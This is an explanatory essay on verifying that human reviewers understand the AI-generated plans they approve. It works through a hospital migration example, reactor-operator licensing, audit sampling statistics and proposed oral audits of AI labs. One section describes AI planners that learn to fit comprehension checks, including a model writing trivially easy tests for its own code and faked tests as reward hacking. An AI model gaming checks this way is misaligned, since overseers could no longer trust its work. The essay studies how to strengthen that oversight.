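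Short notice gives the reviewer less time to cram. An hour is enough to learn what happens at step 31, but probably not to work through 40 steps. The examiner can also ask for evidence from before the approval, such as questions the reviewer sent to the engineers, dated predictions, or a note of what would have made them reject the plan. A chatbot can write such a note too, so the examiner should ask the reviewer about its contents.

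### Planners that learn to fit the check

With AI plans, even honest reviewers who try hard may pass a check without understanding the plan, because the system that writes the plans (the planner) can change so that its plans suit the questions.

Developers may train an AI planner to write plans that reviewers approve. If approval requires passing a comprehension check, training favours whatever helps reviewers pass. Clearer explanations and simpler plans help, and those are welcome. But putting the answers to the usual questions in a summary also helps, as does leaving out anything that might confuse a reviewer.

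If the hospital always asks for the last step from which it can go back without losing orders, a planner trained in this way might begin every summary with "Last safe return: step 17". That is true and useful, but it lets a reviewer answer the examiner's best question by recalling the summary. If the hospital never asks about allergy checks, mentioning that they stop working between steps 18 and 23 gains the planner nothing and may lose it approvals.

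This can happen without the planner intending to deceive anyone. It could happen even without training, if a hospital tries several AI systems and keeps the one whose plans pass the check fastest.

Experiments with code give the argument some support. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code. Bodkin and colleagues also cite incomplete implementations and faked tests as examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. But computers can score code thousands of times an hour. Reviewers' answers arrive slowly and vary from person to person, so a planner might learn to exploit them more slowly, or not at all.

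The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues also suggests why the planner should not write the questions. A system rewarded when reviewers pass has an incentive to write easy questions. Even without that reward, its oversights would carry over into the questions, as they would into an answer key. Engineers should write the questions, or a separate AI system that is not rewarded when reviewers pass. Whoever writes them should work from the steps of the plan before reading the planner's summary.

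Even when an independent author writes the questions, the planner can learn what that author usually asks if developers train it on past questions and results. The hospital can test for this by keeping some kinds of question out of the planner's training. Suppose the pass rate on the usual questions rises from 60% to 90% in six months, but stays at 60% on the excluded kinds, which are of similar difficulty. The plans have then probably become better suited to the usual questions without becoming easier to understand. With 50 checks of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 30 percentage points would be about 14 to 46, so the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

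If the planner received none of the results, it could no longer learn which explanations confuse people. The hospital could instead collect that information from volunteers who read old plans and have no part in approving new ones.

### What each remedy costs

Every remedy has a price, and each leaves some way of passing without understanding.

| Route | Remedy | Cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
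| Guessing | Open questions, few attempts | Someone has to score the answers | Guessing the part one doesn't know |
| Clues in the questions | A trial on engineers who haven't read the plan | Their time, for each new set | Clues that they miss too |
| Memorised answers | Fresh questions that depend on this plan | An engineer must analyse every plan, and scores become harder to compare | Learning the examiner's habits |
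| Shared answers | Different questions for each reviewer, no personal penalty for failing | More questions to write, and less pressure on careless reviewers | Deadlines, and superiors who ask for help |
| Rehearsed explanation | Follow-up questions | An examiner who knows the plan well enough to improvise | Coaching by someone who foresees the follow-ups |
| AI help during the check | A meeting with no aids except the plan | Time together, and more false fails | Answers that an AI supplied beforehand |
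| Study after the approval | Short notice, evidence dated before the approval | Interrupted work, and notes on every plan | Notes that an AI wrote |
| A planner that fits the check | Questions from an independent source, hidden from the planner | A second analysis of the plan, and less feedback on clarity | Dangers that both sources overlook |

Removing the personal penalty is easy, but it addresses only some motives for cheating. GBH's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch the Grades* (2014) reported that after the Malmstrom scandal, the Air Force made its tests pass or fail and stopped recording individual scores. An officer who could already score 90% no longer had a reason to cheat for the last ten points. The change would do less to deter people like the EY staff who kept failing, because they would still have to pass.

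The hospital can make failing the check easier to accept by letting a reviewer who fails hand the plan to a colleague, with no entry in their personnel file. It should still punish cheating, or reviewers would risk nothing by trying it. But failing still delays the migration while the colleague reads the plan, and if the wards have already called in extra staff for the night, the reviewer will feel pressure to pass regardless of the penalties. The check should therefore take place before anyone makes arrangements that depend on its result.

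## Certifying the reviewer or checking each plan

Most safeguards against false passes take time on every plan, because someone has to analyse it and write new questions. A hospital could instead examine its reviewers once and let those who pass approve plans of a certain kind without being tested on each one. Regulators license reactor operators and pilots similarly. But a licence shows only that a reviewer is able to understand such plans, and they may still approve one without understanding it.

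### What each can establish

An organisation that examines reviewers only occasionally can give them a long exam. If a reviewer would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, their score will typically be off by about 5 percentage points on a 75-question exam and about 13 on a ten-question check. The organisation can also try out the questions on many people and have reviewers rehearse emergencies that most plans don't involve.

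The exam cannot show whether a reviewer read a particular plan carefully. In the earlier invented example, reviewers did not understand the plan in 40 of 100 reviews. Suppose the reviewer lacked the knowledge to understand it in 15 of these, and was capable but tired or hurried in the other 25. With a perfect exam, those 15 plans would go to capable reviewers instead. Capable reviewers misunderstand 25 of every 85 plans, so they would misunderstand about 4 of the 15. The number of misunderstood plans would fall from 40 to about 29.

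Adding the exam to that example's check on each plan would reduce the share of passes without understanding from 16% to about 10%. The exam would help more if ignorance caused most of the misunderstandings, and less if haste did.

Checking each plan has a different weakness. A reviewer can learn enough about one database migration to answer questions on it and still not know what to do when the database fails in a way the plan doesn't mention.

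### How the United States licenses reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run and supervise the controls of American nuclear power plants. The rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* summarises the exams.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Written exam | 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80% |
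| Extra questions for senior operators | 25 more questions, with pass marks of 70% on these and 80% overall |
| Operating test | A walk through the plant and a demonstration on its simulator |
| Staying active | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter |
| Returning after a lapse | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant |
| Requalification | A training programme of at most 24 months with a written exam, and an operating test every year |
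| Expiry | After six years, or when the operator leaves the company |

The written exam covers theory as well as the plant. Its subjects include heat transfer, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, according to the NRC. An operator who fails to requalify may have to complete more training before returning to work.

Before a simulator exam, examiners have to agree on what counts as failing a critical task. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives an example of a bad criterion, which requires the operator to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. "Close the new system if the allergy copy fails" has the same fault, because a reviewer who closed it the next morning would have complied. The hospital's criterion should require the reviewer to close the system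 before a doctor enters another order.

Most applicants pass. In the 2016 fiscal year, NRC staff examined 502 people, and the pass rates for the two kinds of licence were about 95% and 94%. An earlier edition of the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* gives pass rates for the operating test alone of 98 to 100% for operators and 96 to 100% for senior operators. These rates could mean that the training is good or that the exams are easy. The plants wrote about 93% of the 2016 exams, subject to the NRC's approval, and they have an interest in their staff passing.

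Weak candidates may also leave before the exam. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who took the senior exam in 2011, from a class of 20 that had started preparing nearly two years earlier. A pass rate based on those ten excludes the rest of the class. The NRC's published trends for 2015 to 2024 also exclude people retaking the exam and cover only first licences, so they do not show how many experienced operators fail to requalify.

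### Pilots, and machines that stay the same

Airlines check their pilots more often. Under the standard US rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and must either pass a check or complete a course of simulator training every six months. To stay current, airline pilots need three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days. Captains also need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft they fly.

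Both systems depend on the machine staying much the same between the exam and the job. A reactor operator's licence covers a single facility and only the controls listed in the licence. The examination standards include guidelines for freezing a plant's procedures while an exam is being prepared. The NRC has trouble examining future operators of a plant under construction because they can't yet walk through the finished plant. According to NRC guidance, designers of new kinds of reactor may need exemptions or other ways of examining operators.

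Bodkin and colleagues point out that such licences certify knowledge of engineered systems whose theory is well understood, whereas advanced AI systems are less well understood. Another difficulty is that the same AI system may propose a database migration one day and a new staff rota the next, and a reviewer's knowledge of databases won't help them assess the rota.

The comparison is closer for a reviewer who sees only one kind of plan, such as database migrations. Databases are also engineered systems with well-understood principles, and an engineer can know them thoroughly without knowing how the AI system arrived at its plan. The hospital can therefore certify reviewers for migrations with some confidence, but an exam for "AI plans" in general would be hard to design.

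### Do exam scores predict performance at work?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can link doctors' exam scores to what later happened to their patients. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure, handled by 2,525 doctors who had all trained abroad. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on a licensing exam had a patient death rate about 4% lower in relative terms. For example, if 5.0% of an average doctor's patients died, about 4.8% of the higher-scoring doctor's patients would die.

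Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication with patients later had a complaint rate about 38% higher.

These are correlations, and better-scoring doctors may differ in other ways, such as how hard they work. But both studies included only licensed doctors, so they could not compare them with people the exams had kept out, and the benefit of having an exam at all may be larger. The differences are big enough to matter across thousands of patients, but much too small for a hospital to judge whether one doctor understood one patient's case, which is the same kind of judgment as whether a reviewer understood the plan they approved.

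### Why a certificate goes stale

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators' skills decay. Automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people the rare cases that the machine can't handle. Those cases are often the hardest, and as automation improves, operators get less of the daily practice that would prepare them. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant still had the skills they had learned by running it manually, which their successors would lack. Many of today's reviewers of migration plans are like that first generation, because they used to carry out migrations themselves.

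The rules for reactor operators partly address this. Time on shift is not enough, because the plant may run normally on every shift. Each year, operators must also practise handling events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years they must practise handling rarer ones, such as a break in the main steam line. They can do this on a simulator.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt a conclusion. As a result, experts lose skills and beginners may never acquire them. Routine approvals also encourage quick judgements, and people do not easily switch to slower, more careful thinking mid-task.

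It also describes how the decline could reinforce itself. If an agent learns from approvals, tired reviewers will teach it to write plans that are easy to skim, and the reviewers will then get even less practice in careful reading.

This is a position paper, and its evidence for a lasting decline is limited. It cites developers' own accounts of losing focus and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity during a task does not show that someone will be worse at it next year. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who used AI were learning a new library, so their lower scores showed that they had learned less, not that they had lost a skill.

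One of the three objections that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, which requires keeping track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points show that reviewing an agent's plan is harder than judging search results, but not that people can't learn to do it, especially if they review similar plans every week and find out how each one went.

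Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper agrees that they are necessary, but notes that using them takes the critical thinking that heavy AI use weakens, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The last objection is that well-aligned AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent, confident answers to accurate ones.

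A certificate should expire even if the decline is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Those who miss planted errors could get a break, a different task or retraining. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Lin and colleagues for periodic comprehension checks without AI.

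The hospital could do this by having each certified reviewer plan and carry out a small migration on a test database every quarter, without AI assistance. The quarterly interval comes from the reactor rules. Nobody has measured how quickly this skill fades, so the hospital should shorten the interval if the exercises go badly.

### Rules for combining the two

A certificate and a check on each plan cover each other's weaknesses, so the hospital can use both without applying both to everything. The following rules are a proposal, since no study has tested such a combination for AI plans:

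1. The hospital defines a class of plans narrowly, for instance "moves records between two named database systems and keeps the old copy for 30 days".
2. Reviewers earn a certificate for that class through a written exam on past plans and a rehearsal in which something goes wrong.
3. A certified reviewer can approve a plan in the class without a check, unless it contains an irreversible step or something new.
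4. A plan outside the class always needs a check, and the certificate doesn't count towards passing it.
5. Repeated failures suspend the certificate until the reviewer has retrained and passed another exam.

Changes in the AI system should also count as new. Reactor operators have to keep up with changes to their plant's design, and a reviewer who has learned how one planner usually behaves may overlook its replacement's mistakes. The hospital could check the first ten plans from any new model, even if they look routine.

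The number of failures that leads to suspension matters because checks are sometimes wrong. Assume, as before, that a check wrongly fails a tenth of the reviewers who understand the plan and wrongly passes a quarter of those who don't. The table compares a reviewer who understands every plan with one who understands 60% of them, over ten checks.

| Rule for suspension | Understands every plan | Understands 60% of plans |
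|---|---|---|
| One failure in ten checks | 65% suspended | 99% suspended |
| Two failures in ten checks | 26% suspended | 92% suspended |
| Three failures in ten checks | 7% suspended | 76% suspended |

Suspending reviewers after one failure would soon leave the hospital with almost nobody to approve plans. Suspending them after three failures in ten checks is more reasonable, but a reviewer who sees few plans that need checks could take years to fail three. A serious misunderstanding, such as believing that the hospital can go back after step 31, should therefore lead to an immediate second check, and to suspension if the reviewer fails that too.

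Suspension gives reviewers a reason to hide what they don't understand, which is why the earlier advice was to keep failures out of personnel files. The hospital can limit the harm by treating a suspension as paid retraining and having enough certified reviewers to fill in. But it can't fully remove the incentive, because people dislike losing a qualification. In the audits Bodkin and colleagues propose, repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release its work. This puts less pressure on any one person but gives colleagues a reason to cover for one another.

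### The hospital's plans under these rules

Three invented plans show how the rules work. The hospital has certified a reviewer for the class described above.

| Plan | Does the certificate cover it? | Check on this plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the canteen's orders to a new database and keep the old one for 30 days | Yes | No |
| Move the medication orders in 40 steps and delete the old database at step 31 | Only in part, because the plan deletes the old copy the same night | Yes |
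| Let an AI agent adjust drug doses overnight | No | Yes, with a pharmacist as the reviewer |

The certificate still helps with the medication plan. The reviewer has already shown that they know why teams stop entries before copying and what a backup can restore, so the examiner doesn't need to ask about either. The questions can all be about the particulars of this plan, such as the gap in allergy checks. If the reviewer misses that gap, another certified reviewer takes over the plan, and the failure counts towards the three.

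An engineer should decide which class a plan belongs to, based on the commands it will run instead of the AI system's description. If plans that count as routine get through faster, the system may come to describe a deletion as "archiving" or "cleaning up". The engineer can also have software search the commands for anything that deletes or overwrites records, and send every plan with such a command for a check.

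## Checking a sample of approvals in depth

Under these rules, most routine plans go ahead once a certified reviewer approves them, without anyone testing whether the reviewer understood them. The hospital can still estimate how often its reviewers understand what they approve by choosing a few approved plans at random and questioning their reviewers in depth before the work starts. Bodkin and colleagues also use samples in their proposed audits of AI laboratories, because a sample can reveal a systematic loss of understanding without slowing all the work.

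### Why a few deep checks can be better than many shallow ones

Suppose a group of hospitals approves 1,000 plans a quarter and wants to know whether its reviewers misunderstand 10% of them or 40%. It could give reviewers a short quiz on every plan. Assume the quiz fails 20% of reviewers who don't understand the plan and 10% of those who do. Or it could question 50 randomly chosen reviewers at length, with a deep check that fails 70% of those who don't understand and 5% of those who do.

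| Plans that reviewers misunderstand | Failures with the quiz on all 1,000 | Failures with the deep check on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | About 6 |
| 40% | 140 | About 16 |

If 140 reviewers fail the quiz, it could mean that reviewers misunderstand 40% of plans and the quiz wrongly fails 10% of those who understand, or that they misunderstand only 10% and the quiz wrongly fails 13%. Few organisations will know a quiz's error rate precisely enough to tell which. The deep check is less ambiguous. If reviewers misunderstood only 10% of plans, it would have to wrongly fail more than a quarter of those who understand to produce 16 failures in 50, and examiners rereading the answers would probably notice.

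Giving the quiz to more people reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make the quiz better. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), distinguishes these two sources of error. An auditor who examines every transaction can still miss a false entry because the procedure is unsuitable or the auditor doesn't recognise the error.

### How many checks are enough

Let *f* be the share of approvals in which the reviewer doesn't understand the plan, and assume for now that the check makes no mistakes. A randomly drawn check ends in a pass with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all end in passes with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

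1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To find at least one failure with probability *d*, the hospital needs *n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*) checks, rounded up. With *f* = 10% and *d* = 90%, this gives 21.9, or 22 checks. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share of failures | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
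| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of checks hardly depends on how many approvals there are, so 22 are enough for 1,000 approvals or 100,000. Sampling saves a small hospital less work. If it approves 30 plans a quarter and its reviewers misunderstand 3 of them, it needs 16 checks for a 90% chance of finding one, and might as well check all 30. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. If reviewers misunderstand 1% of plans, it takes 230 checks to have a 90% chance of finding one.

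Finding a failure is easier than measuring how common failures are. If all 22 reviewers pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%, because at that rate 22 passes in a row would happen 5% of the time. Comparing quarters takes larger samples. The hospital needs about 32 checks in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 40%, and about 200 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

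Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with at least 22 audits. They expect that serious failures may be too rare in the pilot to judge the method, so they would also count smaller gaps in understanding. If 40% of audits revealed a smaller gap, there would be about nine in 22 audits, and a trend would be easier to notice among nine gaps than among one or two serious failures.

### When the check itself makes mistakes

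If a check catches only 70% of the reviewers who don't understand, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 7%, and the hospital needs 32 checks instead of 22. If it catches only half of them, the hospital needs 45. After 22 passes with no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 18% with the 70% check, compared with about 13% if the check caught everyone who didn't understand.

The check can also fail reviewers who understand the plan. Suppose reviewers misunderstand 10% of plans, and the check catches 70% of these cases but also fails 5% of the reviewers who do understand. In 1,000 checks, there would be 70 correct failures and 45 false ones, so about 4 in 10 failures would be false. Even if the check caught every misunderstanding, about 3 in 10 failures would be false.

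The chance of at least one failure is then much less informative. Even if every reviewer understood every plan, 22 checks would produce at least one failure 68% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly treat a first failure as a reason for closer scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the hospital's reviewers have stopped reading.

The hospital can correct for both errors if it knows roughly how large they are. If *s* is the share of reviewers without understanding whom the check fails, *e* the share of the others whom it wrongly fails, and *r* the observed failure rate, then

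*f* = (*r* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

If 23 of 200 reviewers fail, *r* is 11.5%, and with the error rates above the estimate is 10%. The range from sampling error alone is about 3% to 17%, and *s* and *e* are also uncertain. The hospital can get rough values for *s* and *e* from the groups it tries its questions on.

When a single failure is disputed, a second examiner can score a recording of the reviewer's answers. Questioning the reviewer again would be less informative because they will have studied the plan in the meantime. For the same reason, Bodkin and colleagues want appeals to rely mainly on the original meeting.

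### When the failures come from one team

Suppose the group's 1,000 approvals come from ten teams with 100 each. Nine teams understand every plan, and the tenth approves everything unread. The overall failure rate is 10%, so checking 22 approvals drawn at random from the whole group will find a failure about 90% of the time.

Now suppose the examiners reduce travel by choosing two teams at random and checking 11 approvals in each. They will find a failure only if one of the two is the careless team, which happens 20% of the time. They learn nothing more after the first check in each team, so 22 checks give them no more information than two.

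Real teams will differ less sharply. Statisticians estimate how many independent checks a clustered sample is worth with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of checks per team and *ρ* is how similar results within a team are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With 11 checks in each of two teams and *ρ* = 0.5, the 22 checks give about as much information as four independent ones. The examiners learn more if they spread their checks over many teams and reviewers.

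Spreading the checks across reviewers helps only if there are enough reviewers. If three people approve all of a hospital's plans, 22 checks may describe last quarter well, but they are weak evidence about next quarter, because one of the three may have left by then.

### Choosing which approvals to check

The simplest method of choosing approvals to check is for a computer to draw from all of them with equal probability. In stratified selection, the examiners divide the approvals into groups, such as departments, and then draw at random within each group. In risk-directed selection, they choose the approvals that look most likely to have gone wrong, such as one where the reviewer signed a 40-step plan after two minutes.

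| Selection | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating the failure rate of all approvals | Finds few failures when they are rare |
| Stratified | Making sure that every department gets some checks | Gives a wrong overall rate unless examiners weight the results |
| Risk-directed | Finding failures with few checks | Says little about the approvals nobody suspected |

The weighting can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose examiners check 25 approvals in a department that made 800, and one reviewer fails. They check another 25 in a department that made 180, and five fail. Scaled up to all the approvals in each department, that is about 32 failures in the first and 36 in the second, so the best estimate is 68 out of 980, or 7%. Adding the results without weighting them would give 6 failures in 50, or 12%.

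Selecting approvals by risk makes rare failures easier to find. If reviewers misunderstand 1% of all the plans they approve but 10% of those they approve suspiciously fast, 22 checks on fast approvals are as likely to find a failure as 230 checks drawn at random from all approvals. This is why Bodkin and colleagues consider warning signs important when the failure rate is low.

Auditors of company accounts combine all these methods. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lets them test every item, pick specific ones or draw a sample. Testing every item may suit cases where there are only a few large items or where software can run the test. Auditors may pick items that are suspicious or unusual, or that have a history of error, but they cannot project the results from those items onto the rest of the accounts.

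Only the results of the sample can be projected to items that weren't examined. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, which implies about $60,000 for the whole list. The auditor then adds to this estimate any errors found in groups of items where every one was examined.

The group of hospitals can do the same with its 1,000 approvals:

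1. It checks all 20 approvals of irreversible plans, and 3 reviewers fail.
2. It draws 49 of the remaining 980 at random, or one in 20, and 5 reviewers fail. This implies about 100 failures among the 980.
3. It picks 15 more that look suspicious, and 9 reviewers fail.

Its estimate for the quarter is 103 failures, or about 10%. This excludes the nine failures from the last step because the estimate of 100 already covers those approvals. Counting all 17 failures in 84 checks would give 20%, which is too high because the examiners deliberately looked for likely failures. The estimate is still rough, since five failures in 49 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 22%.

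If the group wants an estimate for the suspicious approvals alone, it can sample at random from a list of them. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial of a programme in which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sends inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces. The results of such a trial apply to hazardous workplaces like those on the agency's list and may not hold for safer ones.

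Examiners can spoil a random sample by leaving out awkward cases. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop a planned audit after a first look at the work, but not if a random or stratified draw selected it. They also want separate reports on sampled and risk-directed audits. Some checks will be impossible, perhaps because the reviewer is on leave. Examiners can treat these the way the PCAOB advises treating missing documents, by counting each one as an error and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If 3 of 22 checks can't take place and the other 19 are passes, the group can't rule out 3 failures in 22.

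The list may also be incomplete. A hospital can't find plans that went ahead without approval by sampling its approvals, just as an auditor can't find missing invoices by sampling the recorded ones. The hospital should compare its approvals with the logs of the systems that carry out plans.

### Whether the chance of a check makes people read

A sample may also improve understanding among reviewers it never selects, if the possibility of a check makes them read more carefully. A reviewer who cares only about their own time has a reason to read the plan if

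*p* × (*s* − *e*) × *C* > *E*

Here *p* is the chance of a check, *C* is the reviewer's loss from a failure, and *E* is the effort saved by not reading. The term *s* − *e* is how much reading lowers the chance of failing.

If reading a plan takes two hours, the hospital checks 5% of approvals, and the error rates are as before, the penalty for failing a check would have to be as bad for the reviewer as about 62 hours of work. The penalty would need to equal 140 hours of work if the hospital checked 22 approvals in 1,000, and about three hours if it checked every approval.

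These penalties are hard to reconcile with keeping failures out of personnel files, or with the blame-free audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. A reviewer who fails could instead be questioned about each of their next 20 plans. If reading and answering take three hours per plan, this would take 60 hours, without any disciplinary action. Most reviewers will also have better reasons to read the plans, such as not wanting to harm patients, so the calculation applies mainly to the least conscientious.

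Workplace inspections provide some field evidence. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.

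The comparison measures how an inspection affects the inspected firm. It can't measure deterrence, because firms in both groups could have been inspected and any fear of inspection would have affected both. Reviewers may likewise read more carefully after a check, but the study is no evidence that colleagues who have only heard about the check will do the same. The analogy is also imperfect because a safety inspector can order a firm to repair a machine, which is easier than getting someone to read attentively.

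Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make researchers more careful, and cite work on accountability that Kathleen Mosier led in 1996. Mosier studied errors that resemble careless approval. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. On six occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. On six other occasions it failed to report an event, and they missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid.

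*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, on whether accountability reduces such errors. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

This is weaker support than it seems, because feeling accountable is different from being held accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their employer does. *Automation Bias*, a related account of research with pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on performance. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was linked to better checking.

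Merely telling people they are responsible may do just as little. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an automated system, people told this spent an average of 55 seconds on one set of detailed data, compared with 48 seconds in the control group. People warned that the system could make errors spent 74 seconds. The times varied widely within each group of about 30, so even the larger difference is uncertain. A hospital should probably tell its reviewers about real errors in past plans as well as about the checks.

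None of these experiments tested random checks on people who approve plans. A group of hospitals could do so by telling half its teams that it will check 5% of their approvals and the other half that it will check 30%. It could then compare the failure rates in the two halves.

The timing of the draw affects both deterrence and measurement. The PCAOB warns auditors that people may work differently when they are being watched. If reviewers know that a plan is in the sample before they approve it, they will read it carefully and neglect the others, and the estimate of their understanding will be too high. Having the computer draw the sample only after reviewers sign makes every approval equally likely to be checked, and the sample then reflects how they normally work.

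### Plans that need a check every time

If reviewers misunderstand 10% of plans, the hospital has a good chance of noticing the problem by checking 22 of 1,000 approvals. But each plan has only a 2.2% chance of being in the sample. If the reviewer of the medication plan has missed the gap in allergy checks, and the in-depth check catches 70% of such reviewers, the chance that the check will stop the plan is about 1.5%.

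The chance of stopping a dangerous plan rises only in proportion to the share of approvals checked. Even if the hospital checked half of all approvals, it would stop the medication plan about 35% of the time. The PCAOB has auditors examine an item whenever they can't justify the risk of skipping it, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the total error they are prepared to tolerate. A plan that could kill a patient or destroy the only copy of a record belongs in that category.

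Sampling can then cover the routine plans, provided they really are routine. If 1% of them contain an irreversible step that nobody noticed, a random sample of 22 has only a 20% chance of including such a plan. The software search for deletions suggested earlier therefore guards against misclassified plans better than a larger sample would.

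## Oral audits by independent examiners

Questioning people in depth takes an examiner who knows the work well and has no stake in the result. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for AI laboratories, in which such examiners question the people responsible for a piece of research and the work stops if those people can't show that they understand it. AI systems now do much of this research, so the staff, like someone who approves an AI system's plan, answer for work they didn't do themselves.

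### How an audit works

An audit covers one "contribution", meaning a unit of research that someone is accountable for and that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. It could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the lab trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of pull requests or the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

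The auditors work inside the lab for months. They need the expertise of specialists in the field, and they get the same kind of introduction as new technical staff. An audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditors choose a contribution and study its specifications, code, results and decision records, without telling the team.
2. They write an agenda of topics and possible follow-up questions. They may use AI to find and learn things, but they must be able to run the meeting from their own understanding.
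3. They notify the lab, which proposes who will attend. The auditors compare the names with the records of who did the work, and can call in others.
4. They hold a meeting of up to about ninety minutes.
5. They grade the team's understanding and write a report. The team can ask for corrections before they publish it.

The team should get too little notice of the meeting to learn what it doesn't already understand, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a notice period. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does, so the team gains nothing by postponing.

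In the meeting, contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after doing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time. The auditors repeat answers in their own words to check that they have understood them, which helps people who are nervous or not speaking their first language.

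### How much the team has to know

The required depth depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What contributors have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, process followed | A thorough understanding |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of a model's behaviour | No more than the industry as a whole understands |

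Model internals are exempt because a model's behaviour emerges from training instead of from code that someone wrote, and nobody can yet reliably explain it by examining the trained model. Under a stricter rule, even careful teams would fail. With the exemption, a team can pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does. A similar exemption would do little harm for the hospital plan, because the reviewer needs to know what happens as a result of the allergy records being at step 23, not why the AI system put them there.

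The auditors judge the team as a whole, since research is too collaborative for one person to know everything. At least one person must be able to answer questions adequately about each important aspect. If an expert leaves, colleagues who keep building on that person's work have to learn it within a set period, such as two months for an important system.

Auditors who judge reviewers as a group can miss a problem that none of the reviewers has noticed. In the hospital, a database engineer might explain the copying well and a pharmacist might explain the allergy checks well, while neither realises that the checks stop working between steps 18 and 23. The audit's grading rules cover how the components work together, so the auditors could fail this team, but only if they asked how the two parts interact. A plan is usually much smaller than a research contribution, so the hospital can also require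 one person to explain how the whole plan fits together.

### Grades and appeals

| Grade | Grounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate answers on everything examined, apart from minor gaps | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a noncritical part, or knowledge lost when a colleague left | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or weak understanding throughout an important part | Development stops, as does any release that depends on the work, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap |

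A halt on a release can cover internal use, which matters because labs use some models long before the public can. Repeated failures can force the lab to withdraw earlier releases.

The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which may be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal, so a team can't delay them by appealing.

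A conditional pass lets work continue until the deadline. This suits a training method the lab can correct later, but not an irreversible step such as step 31 of the hospital plan.

### Two invented audits

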